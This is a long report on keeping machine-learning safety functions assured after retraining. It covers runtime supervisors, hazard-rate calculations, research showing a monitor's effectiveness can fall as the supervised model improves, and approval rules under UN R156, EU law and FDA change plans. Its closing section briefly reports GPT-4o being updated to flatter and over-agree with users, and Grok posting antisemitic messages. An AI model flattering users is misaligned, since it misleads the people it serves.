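Leading indicators give more data than accident statistics. Picardi and colleagues suggest monitoring how often a car makes an emergency stop or hands control back to its driver. But after retraining, such an indicator may no longer predict harm. If the new network is more confident when it is wrong, low-confidence detections become rarer while dangerous errors become more common. Herd and Heinemann propose keeping leading and lagging indicators under separate claims, so that an early warning can lower confidence in the assurance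 argument immediately while accident statistics accumulate. The developer should also check after each retraining that the leading indicators still respond to known errors, for example by replaying recordings in which the new network misses a sign.

Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce, so there is little practical experience to show how well they work. Until there are more applications, a safety performance indicator that stays within its threshold after an update is a reason to keep the new model in service, but weak grounds for skipping pre-release tests.

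## Limiting what depends on the learned component

A manufacturer can reduce how much of the assurance argument must be renewed after each retraining by designing the product so that fewer safety claims depend on the model. A conventional supervisor (a separate function that checks or limits the model's output) enforces the safety limits. The main safety claim then rests on the supervisor, which stays the same when the model changes. This can avoid much of the testing, provided that the supervisor catches the new model's mistakes as reliably as it caught the old one's.

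### A supervisor for the guillotine

Suppose the manufacturer puts the light beams back on the guillotine and now uses the network to speed up the work, by having it start each cut as soon as the camera images show that the operator's hands are clear. The light-beam controller still disconnects the motor's power whenever something breaks a beam, whatever the network commands. Starting a cut while a hand is in the opening is an unsafe output, but it injures the operator only if the light-beam controller also fails. The manufacturer can keep its evidence for the beams, the contacts and the brake when it retrains the network.

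This pattern, called the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers and for updating control software while a system is running, so frequent model changes are close to its intended use.

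### Fallbacks, limits and barrier functions

Clause 10 of TR 5469 describes an architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to improving only the AI. One such architecture switches to a fallback without AI when a monitor detects a problem. The fallback can be as simple as turning off the power. On the guillotine, it could require the operator to hold down a button with each hand to make a cut.

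The monitor can check the network's inputs, outputs or internal state. Input checks look for images unlike the training data, so the manufacturer has to revise them when the training data change. Output checks compare the network's commands with a known limit, which can stay the same when the training data change.

A supervisor can also restrict the network's outputs without switching it off. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so tight that the model ends up imitating the limiter, which cancels the benefit of using the model. For example, a network might choose the speed of a warehouse cart that brakes at 2 m/s². The cart needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s, which is 1 metre at 2 m/s and 9 metres at 6 m/s. If obstacles can be as close as 1 metre, a fixed speed limit has to be 2 m/s everywhere, and the network would probably drive at that limit most of the time.

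A barrier function makes the limit depend on the situation. For the cart, it could be:

barrier = distance to the nearest obstacle − v²/4

The supervisor accepts any command that keeps the barrier value above zero, and it applies the brakes before the value reaches zero. With 9 metres clear, the cart can travel at almost 6 m/s. The proof that the cart stops in time depends on the brakes and the distance sensor but not on the network's weights, so it remains valid after retraining.

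The proof is only as reliable as its mathematical model of the machine. For example, if the formula omits a delay of 0.1 seconds, a machine moving at 6 m/s travels 0.6 metres that the formula doesn't account for. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports physical tests in which a Simplex system kept its sideways deviation below the 1-metre limit in three runs. However, the real system behaved in ways that the model omitted, so the researchers had to add safety margins.

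### What the manufacturer has to prove about separation

The supervisor takes the network out of the safety function, so the network's usage level changes from A1 to C or D. Level C usually applies, because the network still affects how often the supervisor has to act. To claim level D, the manufacturer would have to show that the guillotine is safe however badly the network behaves. If the operator reaches into the opening 60 times an hour and the network starts a cut every time, the light-beam controller could miss no more than one in 60 million unsafe outputs to keep the hazard rate at 10⁻⁶ per hour. The distinction matters most for Class III models and online learning, which the example classification in TR 5469 allows only at level D.

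IEC 61508 has its own conditions for treating a control system as outside the safety-related system. Omron's *Do control systems that place demands on a safety related system*, which reproduces an explanation by IEC, summarises them:

- The safety argument allows for more than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures of the control system per hour.
- The developer demonstrates that the control system achieves the rate allowed for.
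- The developer identifies all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- The control system is separate from and independent of every safety-related system.

Retraining can affect all of these except the allowance. The new network needs its own evidence that it stays within the permitted rate, and it may fail in ways the old one did not.

To be independent, the supervisor must run as a separate program, and the network must not be able to change the supervisor's settings, use up its processor time or delay its signal to the brake. An update file for the network must not be able to overwrite the supervisor's software. The two should also have different sensors where possible, because if they share a camera, the same glare can make both fail. This is a common cause failure, in which one event disables several channels.

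Physical effects can also undermine the separation. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) defines the process safety time as the time between a failure that could cause a hazardous event and the deadline for completing the protective action. Suppose the blade takes 0.4 seconds to reach a hand, and the supervising light-beam controller needs 0.25 seconds to detect the hand and stop the blade. If the retrained network runs the blade twice as fast, the available time falls to 0.2 seconds and the unchanged controller acts too late. The controller therefore has to limit the blade's speed as well.

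### Calculating the hazard rate

With a supervisor in place, the rate of hazardous events depends on two numbers:

hazard rate = unsafe outputs per hour × chance that the supervisor misses one

Suppose the old network produces one unsafe output per 1,000 hours and the supervisor misses one in 1,000 of them. The hazard rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. After the manufacturer retrains the network, its total errors fall from 40 to 20 per 1,000 hours. Most of the old errors were unnecessary waits, but five of the new ones are unsafe outputs. If the supervisor still misses one in 1,000 unsafe outputs, the hazard rate rises fivefold to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, even though the network makes half as many errors overall.

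| Version | Unsafe outputs per 1,000 hours | Supervisor misses | Hazard rate per hour | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| Retrained, more unsafe outputs | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 years |
| Retrained, fewer but harder to catch | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 years |

IEC notes that the demand rate to use in the formula is the rate of events in which harm would occur without the safety function, which may be lower than the rate at which the function is triggered. The operator breaks the beams with every reach into the opening, but only reaches that coincide with a command to cut are demands on the supervisor.

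The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If the contacts that cut the motor's power weld together, the supervisor misses every unsafe output until somebody repairs them. The manufacturer has to add the risk from such hardware failures separately. When demands are frequent, that risk depends mainly on how often the contacts weld.

A manufacturer that expects to retrain can design the system to tolerate a worse model. It might allow for five unsafe outputs per 1,000 hours and design a supervisor that misses at most one in 5,000 of them, which keeps the hazard rate at or below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Under the 3/p rule, each new network needs about 600 failure-free hours to show that it meets this limit on unsafe outputs, and it can accumulate them in shadow operation. Demonstrating the hazard rate directly would take 3 million hours.

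The supervisor's miss chance is harder to establish. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 unsafe outputs without a miss. If the network produces one unsafe output per 1,000 hours, collecting them in service takes 3 million hours, as long as testing the network and supervisor together would take. The manufacturer has to provoke unsafe outputs on a test bench or in simulation, or give a physical reason why the miss chance does not depend on the network. The light beams almost provide such a reason, because they detect a hand in the same way whichever network commanded the cut. But the miss chance could still depend on the network if a thin finger can pass between two beams and the retrained network is worse at recognising thin fingers.

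### When a better model makes the vehicle less safe

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a safety monitor remains equally effective as the model it supervises learns. They saved five versions of a neural network at different stages of learning to drive a simulated car. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They ran each version of the network through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the runs with it.

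The table compares the two versions that crashed least on their own. In each pair of figures, the first is for the earlier version and the second is for the further-trained version.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
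| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Further training made the network safer by itself but made the complete car less safe in all four kinds of traffic. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, training reduced the network's crash rate by 26% when it drove alone, but increased the crash rate of the car with its monitor by 18%. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor used to prevent, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who assumed the monitor was still as effective would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

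The simulated car was far too dangerous for real roads, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common. The monitor still reduced crashes for every version. But their results show that a safety argument cannot simply assume that the miss chance stays the same when the model changes. They conclude that developers have to assess the model and monitor together after every change, which removes much of the saving that the monitor seemed to offer.

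### Supervising perception

Perception is the hardest task to supervise because it often has no simple safe envelope. A supervisor can calculate whether a cart has room to stop, but if a network reports an empty road, the supervisor can't detect a missed pedestrian without another source of information about the road. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe the limited performance of verifiable safety monitors as a major bottleneck. Such systems normally prohibit the monitor from using the learned component's outputs. Their design allows it under conditions that they prove preserve safety. A developer who relies on such a proof has to check that its conditions still hold for the retrained model.

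Some supervisors check the network's outputs for inconsistencies over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one on a pedestrian detector in the same driving simulator that Terrosi and colleagues used. The safety requirement was that the network must detect a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network violated this requirement 31 times without giving any warning. The supervisor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

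This is a useful result for a program that needs less than 0.1% of the network's computing time, but two misses in 31 is a miss rate of 6.5%, far above one in 1,000. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. In both missed cases, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against it, but as written the rule requires knowing that the object is a pedestrian, which is information available in the simulator but not in a car on the road.

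Yang and Wang describe their approach as independent of how the network was trained. This claim seems too strong, because the rule uses the network's confidence score, and retraining can make a network more confident when it is wrong.

They also suggest retraining the network on the failures that the monitor records. This is sensible, but it can make the old miss chance badly misleading. Suppose retraining eliminates all 29 failures that the monitor caught but neither of the two it missed. The monitor then catches none of the remaining failures. The car is exactly as safe as before, since two failures still get through, but an engineer who multiplied the two remaining failures by the old miss chance of 2 in 31 would expect only 0.13 to get through.

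A developer can also train the monitor. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that receives the same inputs as the main model and predicts the risk that the model's output is unsafe. Such a monitor learns to predict the mistakes of one model, so a developer who retrains that model has to at least retest the monitor and probably retrain it. If the monitor can stop the machine automatically, it is also an AI component at usage level A1, and the manufacturer has to assure it as part of the safety function.

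A person can be the supervisor instead, but TR 5469 cautions that this may not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because the car seems to be driving too carefully.

### Checking models against each other

Where no simple supervisor exists, several models can vote, like the three sensors in the earlier braking example. Suppose three networks each miss 1% of hands, and the guillotine stops if at least two detect one. The group misses about 3 hands in 10,000 if the networks' misses are independent, but about 12 if a tenth of each network's misses are common to all three.

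Retraining can create such common mistakes, for example when the manufacturer retrains all three networks on images with the same wrong labels. TR 5469 recommends diversity in development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. Conventional software raises the same concern. *GURU* (2026) reports that, in operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy, and that design diversity is the established defence.

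*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with supervision in a mathematical model of automated motorway driving. Three voting channels kept the car running longest, provided that correct channels rarely disagreed. A layered design with a driving system, a checker and a fallback was safer over the period studied. These results depend on assumed failure rates, including 10⁻⁵ per hour for both the checker and the system it checks. A checker that needs its own picture of the surrounding traffic is more complex than a device such as a row of light beams.

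Voting channels can also disagree when all of them are working correctly, for example when one would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right. In the model, the voting design that disagreed most often was the least safe of all, because each disagreement triggered an emergency manoeuvre with a 15% chance of going wrong. This makes it hard to decide how to retrain the channels, because updating one at a time with different data reduces the risk of a shared mistake but may make the updated channel disagree more often with the two old ones.

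## When an updated model needs a new approval

A manufacturer that has retrained its model, repeated the tests and updated the assurance argument may still need outside approval to release the new version. Whether it does depends on what the earlier certificate or approval covers and which changes the law exempts. The rules for cars, machinery, medical devices and high-risk AI systems set different thresholds, and several are less strict about changes that the manufacturer planned before the first approval.

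### What a certificate covers

IEC 61508 requires an independent functional safety assessment but not a certificate. Manufacturers often pay for a certificate anyway, because customers would rather rely on a specialist such as TÜV SÜD or exida than review the safety case themselves. How retraining affects a certificate depends on what the certificate covers.

| Subject of the certificate | Example | After retraining |
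|---|---|---|
| A configuration | A hand detector with listed hardware, software and weights | Does not cover the new version |
| A development process | The procedure for building and testing detectors | Still valid if the manufacturer followed the procedure |
| An organisation | The company's system for managing updates | Still valid until it expires or the issuer withdraws it |

A valid process certificate provides little information about a particular retrained network. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ImageNet networks that differed in robustness, but an auditor of the training procedure would have found no difference between them.

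Evidence about a configuration is more specific but expires sooner. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment, and concludes that the evidence cannot be presumed valid after a material change. Most disputes about new approvals concern which changes are material.

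How independent the assessor must be also varies. Under ISO 26262, the assessor of an ASIL D function must be independent of the developing department's management, resources and authority to release the product, but can work for the same company. Vehicle type approval also involves a public authority.

Assessors issue functional safety certificates against standards that set requirements, such as IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and, for machine controls, ISO 13849. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sets no requirements, but it helps assessors decide what extra evidence to request for a neural network. They can also check a component against the voluntary requirements in ISO/PAS 8800.

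Some assessment organisations write their own criteria. Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and classifies ships, published *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* in 2025. The guidelines recommend how to assess a system's data, development, monitoring and maintenance, but exclude language models and the integration of a learned component into a larger system. An assessor could apply them to a ship's obstacle detector, but would need other criteria for the detector's effect on the steering.

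### Car software updates under UN Regulation 156

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a new car model needs type approval. A public authority approves the design before sale, usually after a technical service has tested a sample vehicle. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, extends this system to software updates.

UN Regulation 156 (2021) defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of digital data and instructions. A network's weights are digital data, so a file of retrained weights is a software update even if the code stays the same.

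The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time. The authority then tests a vehicle to confirm that the documented measures are in place, and approves the vehicle type with regard to updates. Neither step approves a particular set of weights. A separate regulation covers approval of the emergency braking.

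Suppose a carmaker retrains its braking network to recognise scooter riders. Under Regulation 156, its procedures have to cover these steps:

1. Identify other systems that depend on the updated one.
2. Determine whether the update affects a type-approved system or any parameter used to approve it.
3. Determine whether the update adds or alters functions, and whether the approval test results still cover the vehicle.
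4. Check that the update is compatible with the hardware and software of the cars that will receive it.
5. Record the update's purpose, the functions it may affect, whether the carmaker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.

After a learned component is retrained, it is hard to decide whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. Strictly, they never do, because they describe the old weights, but a looser reading lets them stand if the car would pass the same tests again. Suppose the original approval relied on 30 test-track runs, none with a scooter. In the earlier example, retraining raised the miss rate for people not on scooters from 10 to 12 in 10,000. The retrained network would probably pass all 30 runs again, and nobody would notice the increase.

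The carmaker first judges whether retraining a model affects an approval. Regulation 156 follows the usual UN procedure for a modified vehicle type, in which the carmaker notifies the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents. The authority may accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for a further test report. But if the carmaker concludes that the retraining affects no approval, the authority may not learn of the retraining until it audits the carmaker or asks for its records.

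Those records can at least show which version a car was running. Regulation 156 provides for an identification number for the software relevant to each approval, and the carmaker changes the number when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. Two cars with the same number can therefore run models with different weights, if the carmaker decided that the retraining did not affect the approval. A register lists the software versions and checksums for each number, so an investigator can still tell the models apart.

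The responsible UN forum has adopted a first series of amendments to these rules, which it considered at its session of 10 to 14 November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The page also summarises a later document on how to interpret the amendments. That document states that updates to cars already on the road require an identification number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update, except for systems for which the manufacturer plans no updates.

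A further proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), would add update provisions to 13 regulations, including those on emergency braking and lane keeping. It would let a manufacturer seek separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones. This could help a carmaker whose newer cars have a different camera and therefore need a differently trained network.

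Countries have also disagreed about who should certify the update process. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a German proposal that the authority approving the vehicle should also issue the certificate for the update management system. Germany had reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where different authorities issued the approval and the certificate. The UK replied that a management system covers the manufacturer's whole organisation, so the change would greatly affect companies that deal with several authorities. In May 2026, the two countries submitted a proposal on the issue with France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The German argument has some merit for retraining, because an authority that knows only the vehicle cannot easily judge how the carmaker decided that new weights leave the approval unaffected.

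### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the same UN forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, numbered 185 in the adopted text, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that independent auditors check the management system, which must cover the whole life cycle, and that virtual test environments must meet credibility criteria.

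This suits a retrained model better than repeating 30 track runs, because the authority can ask which claims in the safety case relied on the old weights. But the answer depends more on judgement, so two authorities could treat the same retraining differently. The drafting group still lists "system updates and thresholds" among its further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Industry groups disagree about when the regulation takes effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, while CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) forecasts implementation around late 2026 or early 2027. At the same session, the UN adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation that also requires a safety case and monitoring after deployment. It is also meant for countries with other certification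 systems, such as the United States.

### A Tesla update that caused false braking

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can send an update without permission, but they have to recall vehicles with a safety defect, even if the remedy is only another update.

In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver-assistance program, to selected owners. Some of the cars then gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. In a recall report to the US road safety regulator covering 11,704 vehicles, Tesla attributed the problem to a loss of communication between two chips in the car's computer. This made neural networks that processed video on one of the chips run less consistently, and the system could miscalculate the speed of other vehicles. Tesla withdrew the version and sent out a corrected one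 within days.

A software update caused the defect, and a later one fixed it. A learned component was involved, but Tesla did not attribute the defect to its weights. Replaying old recordings through the network on a laboratory computer would probably have missed the fault, because it arose in the car's onboard computer. Tests of the complete system in a car would have been more likely to expose it, if they reproduced the conditions in which the chips lost contact.

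Regulation 156 probably would not have prevented this. It requires that a car be able to return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, after an update fails or is interrupted. In this case the update installed successfully, but the new version was unsafe. The authority would have examined the update beforehand only if Tesla had concluded that it affected an approved system.

Approving every update in advance also delays fixes. A six-week review of the correction would have left owners with the faulty version for that whole time. A carmaker can avoid most of this delay by keeping the previous approved version available. It can then withdraw a bad update immediately, and the authority can review the replacement without time pressure.

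### Machinery with self-evolving behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. For some products, the manufacturer cannot assess conformity alone and needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. These products include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

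The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term might cover only components that keep learning in service, in which case the guillotine's hand detector, with its fixed weights, would fall outside this entry. Or it might cover any safety component whose behaviour comes from training. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better, but it would leave out most of the neural networks that manufacturers are likely to use in safety functions. A guillotine manufacturer should settle the question with a notified body before relying on its own assessment.

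If a notified body has examined and certified the type, the manufacturer has to report changes that may affect conformity, and the notified body decides whether the certificate needs an addition. This applies to the machines that the manufacturer goes on producing. For machines already in use, the main test is whether somebody has made a "substantial modification", by physical or digital means. The change counts as one only if all of the following are true:

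- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Suppose a print shop hires a contractor to fine-tune the hand detector for transparent film, and the new version often misses hands behind the film. If the shop then needs an extra row of light beams, wired into the safety controller, the fine-tuning was probably a substantial modification.

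The definition seems better suited to physical alterations than to new weights. If fine-tuning makes the detector miss twice as many hands, the risk has increased, but the remedy may be to restore the old weights or retrain the network rather than add a guard. The modification might then fall below the threshold even though it was dangerous. The machine would still have to be safe under other rules, but the change would not require a new conformity assessment.

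### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but with a different meaning. A substantial modification to a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks emergency calls by urgency, requires a new conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management under the Act, adapts the legal definition. A change made after the system is on the market counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the applicable requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

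Whether an unplanned change requires a new assessment depends on what it means to "affect" compliance. Suppose the provider retrains the emergency-call system on recent calls without having planned to. On a narrow reading, the change affects compliance only if the system stops complying, so the provider can release any version that passes its tests. On a broader reading, a change affects compliance whenever the provider has to demonstrate compliance again, so almost every unplanned retraining would need a new assessment. The broader reading is closer to functional safety practice, since test results for the old weights do not apply to the new ones, but it would make small corrections expensive.

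The CEN-CENELEC draft does not resolve this, but it requires providers to review both planned and unintended changes. If necessary, they must then deal with any risk that they had not documented and accepted at the previous conformity assessment. For the emergency-call system, such a risk could be a new tendency to give low priority to callers with a particular accent. The draft also recommends linking each version of the system to the versions of its models and to its datasets.

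The Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out a new conformity assessment themselves, without an outside assessor. Most vehicle systems are largely exempt from its high-risk requirements because type-approval law covers those systems.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied its high-risk requirements from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text for the dates and for how the Act applies to machinery.

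### Approving changes in advance

US law on medical devices has the most developed procedure for approving a model change before the developer makes it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices for sale as equivalent to an existing device. The manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a major change in intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve or clear a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

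The four laws treat planned changes differently.

| Law | Change that can lead to a new approval or assessment | Effect of planning it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Affects a type-approved system or the validity of its test results | No exemption; the manufacturer assesses every update |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Increases risk and makes certain further protection necessary | Not a substantial modification |
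| EU AI Act | Affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Not a substantial modification if the initial assessment covered it |
| US medical device law | Could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly changes the intended use | No new submission if the change follows an authorised plan |

The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in final form in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. As a hypothetical example, a program looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from four types of camera, and its manufacturer expects to add a fifth.

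**Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and their expected effect on performance. Here it would retrain the network with images from the fifth camera, keeping the same architecture and intended use. A plan to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague, because the FDA could not tell which tests would be relevant. Detecting a second disease would be a new use and would ordinarily need its own submission.

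The **modification protocol** covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure. The manufacturer might commit to collecting 2,000 new images from at least five clinics, keeping 500 of them out of training, and releasing the network only if it finds at least 90% of diseased eyes on every camera. If the network finds 93% on the new camera but only 88% on an old one, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The protocol also covers what happens if the network fails, how clinics learn about the update and how the manufacturer monitors it afterwards.

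In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It also has to consider how the changes interact. For example, if most of the fifth camera's images came from young people, adding that camera could make a later retraining for older patients less reliable.

The plan is more specific than a certificate under Regulation 156 because it includes a pass mark for each type of change, which the FDA reviews before the manufacturer trains the new model. Under Regulation 156, a vehicle authority certifies the carmaker's general procedure for deciding about updates, but the certificate does not include a pass mark for a retrained braking network.

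### The exemption in Article 43(4)

Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a shorter version of the same idea for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are on the market. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

Offline retraining fits the Act's wording on continued learning poorly, because a recital describes such learning as automatic adaptation, and a model retrained offline does not learn while it is in service. The provider of the emergency-call system can instead rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. CEN-CENELEC's draft supports this broader approach, since its clause on pre-determined changes can apply to continuous learning and to "other situations".

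That clause closely resembles the FDA's plan. The technical documentation can include a description of the changes and their expected effect on performance, a step-by-step modification procedure with test methods and numerical limits, and an impact assessment that covers how one change affects another. It also provides for identifying each version, so that a regulator does not examine the wrong version's documentation.

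The main difference is who reviews the plan. The FDA examines it before authorising the device, whereas an AI Act provider that carries out its own conformity assessment also judges its own plan. Much of the draft clause is worded as things providers "can" do, so two plans could differ greatly in detail. A provider could describe the planned change as "regular retraining on new data", with no limits on the data or the results, and argue that every later version was foreseen. An exemption on that basis would remove almost all control over updates, so authorities have good reason to accept only plans with specific changes and measurable criteria.

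### What advance approval can and cannot control

A change plan specifies what the developer may do and which tests the retrained model must pass. That model does not exist at the time of approval, so nobody knows how it will behave. How far the approval can be trusted therefore depends on how good those tests are.

D'Amour and colleagues compared eye-disease models that differed clearly only on a camera type absent from the training data, which came from four other types. If a plan allows retraining but requires tests only on the original four, a better and a worse model could both pass, and the manufacturer would have no reason to prefer the better one. A plan to add the fifth type would naturally include tests on it, but the same problem arises with any condition nobody thought to test, such as a scratched lens.

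Repeated attempts weaken the test further. Suppose a model that falls slightly short of the required performance has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer trains ten such models and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one. It should also specify who holds the test data, because under an authorised plan the manufacturer normally runs the tests itself and the FDA does not review each result before release. For more independence, an outside laboratory could keep the test images and report only whether the model passed.

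Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows each release to lose at most 50 correct answers in 10,000 compared with the previous release. After 12 monthly releases, the model could be wrong on 600 cases that the originally approved version got right, even though every comparison passed. Comparing each release with the originally approved version as well would reveal the accumulated loss. Under a related safeguard in US law, a manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one may use only the version of the existing device from before any changes made under a change control plan.

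In *ARC-2*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) make the approved version the permanent reference for robots and other autonomous systems. They define compliance as the distance between the system's current state and a certified region, and require a response when that distance exceeds a set margin. They consider a fixed version number unsuitable for models that keep learning or that developers adjust with small added sets of weights. For these models, they propose measuring the distance from a pre-approved range of changes, and cite the FDA's plans as a template.

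Anyone using a distance measure still has to decide what to measure. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can observe the distance directly as a single number, so the system has to rely on several indirect measurements. A retrained hand detector might match the certified one on speed, average confidence and number of stops per day, and still miss hands in blue gloves. The proposal also has no experimental results showing that such measurements would reveal a dangerous change soon enough.

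Two of their rules would be useful in any change plan. First, a change in the surroundings calls for a new certification or a revised operational design domain, even if the model is the same, because the approved version is no longer a valid reference. Second, any confirmed failure that led to a recertification becomes a mandatory test in that recertification.

A common complaint is that change plans are too narrow. A manufacturer has to predict its changes before the first approval and still needs a new approval for any it did not predict, which will often include a new network architecture or a change prompted by an unexpected hazard. Broader plans would avoid more submissions, but the tests would have to cover a wider range of possible models, and the authority would know less about what it was approving. For a safety function, a narrow plan with demanding tests is easier to defend, because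 the original assessment provides the least evidence about the changes the plan leaves out.

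## How frontier AI developers and laws handle model updates

In the United States and the EU, no public authority has to approve an update to a frontier model before release in the way that a vehicle authority approves a braking system. The developer decides whether the new version needs a full safety assessment, a few quick tests or neither, usually under a framework it wrote and can change. Some laws now require documentation when a model changes, but they leave most of the judgement to the developer.

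### What changes behind one product name

A person who uses the same chatbot in March and in June may be using two different systems. Developers can change any of these parts:

| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Provides general abilities learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training | Train a larger network from scratch |
| Post-training | Shapes how the model answers and acts | Add reinforcement learning on longer tasks |
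| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language | Ask for shorter answers |
| Tools | Let the model run programs or reach other services | Connect a web browser |
| Safety filters | Block harmful requests and answers, often with separate small models | Block at a lower risk score |
| Routing | Chooses which model or server handles a request | Send hard questions to a larger model |

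Only changes to the first two involve new weights, but the others can affect behaviour just as much. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. The company blamed outdated instructions in code outside the language model. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made some answers worse. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of the model's requests.

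Developers also retrain models without renaming them. By early May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The update of 25 April made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI released it after standard tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the problem and then restored the previous version of the model.

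New model names also appear every few months. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model needed stronger safeguards before release, and its *Safety* news page lists the 5 November launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

### Compute, capability and time as triggers

Anthropic once used a numerical rule to decide when to reassess a model. Under the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment only if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last model to have one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power.

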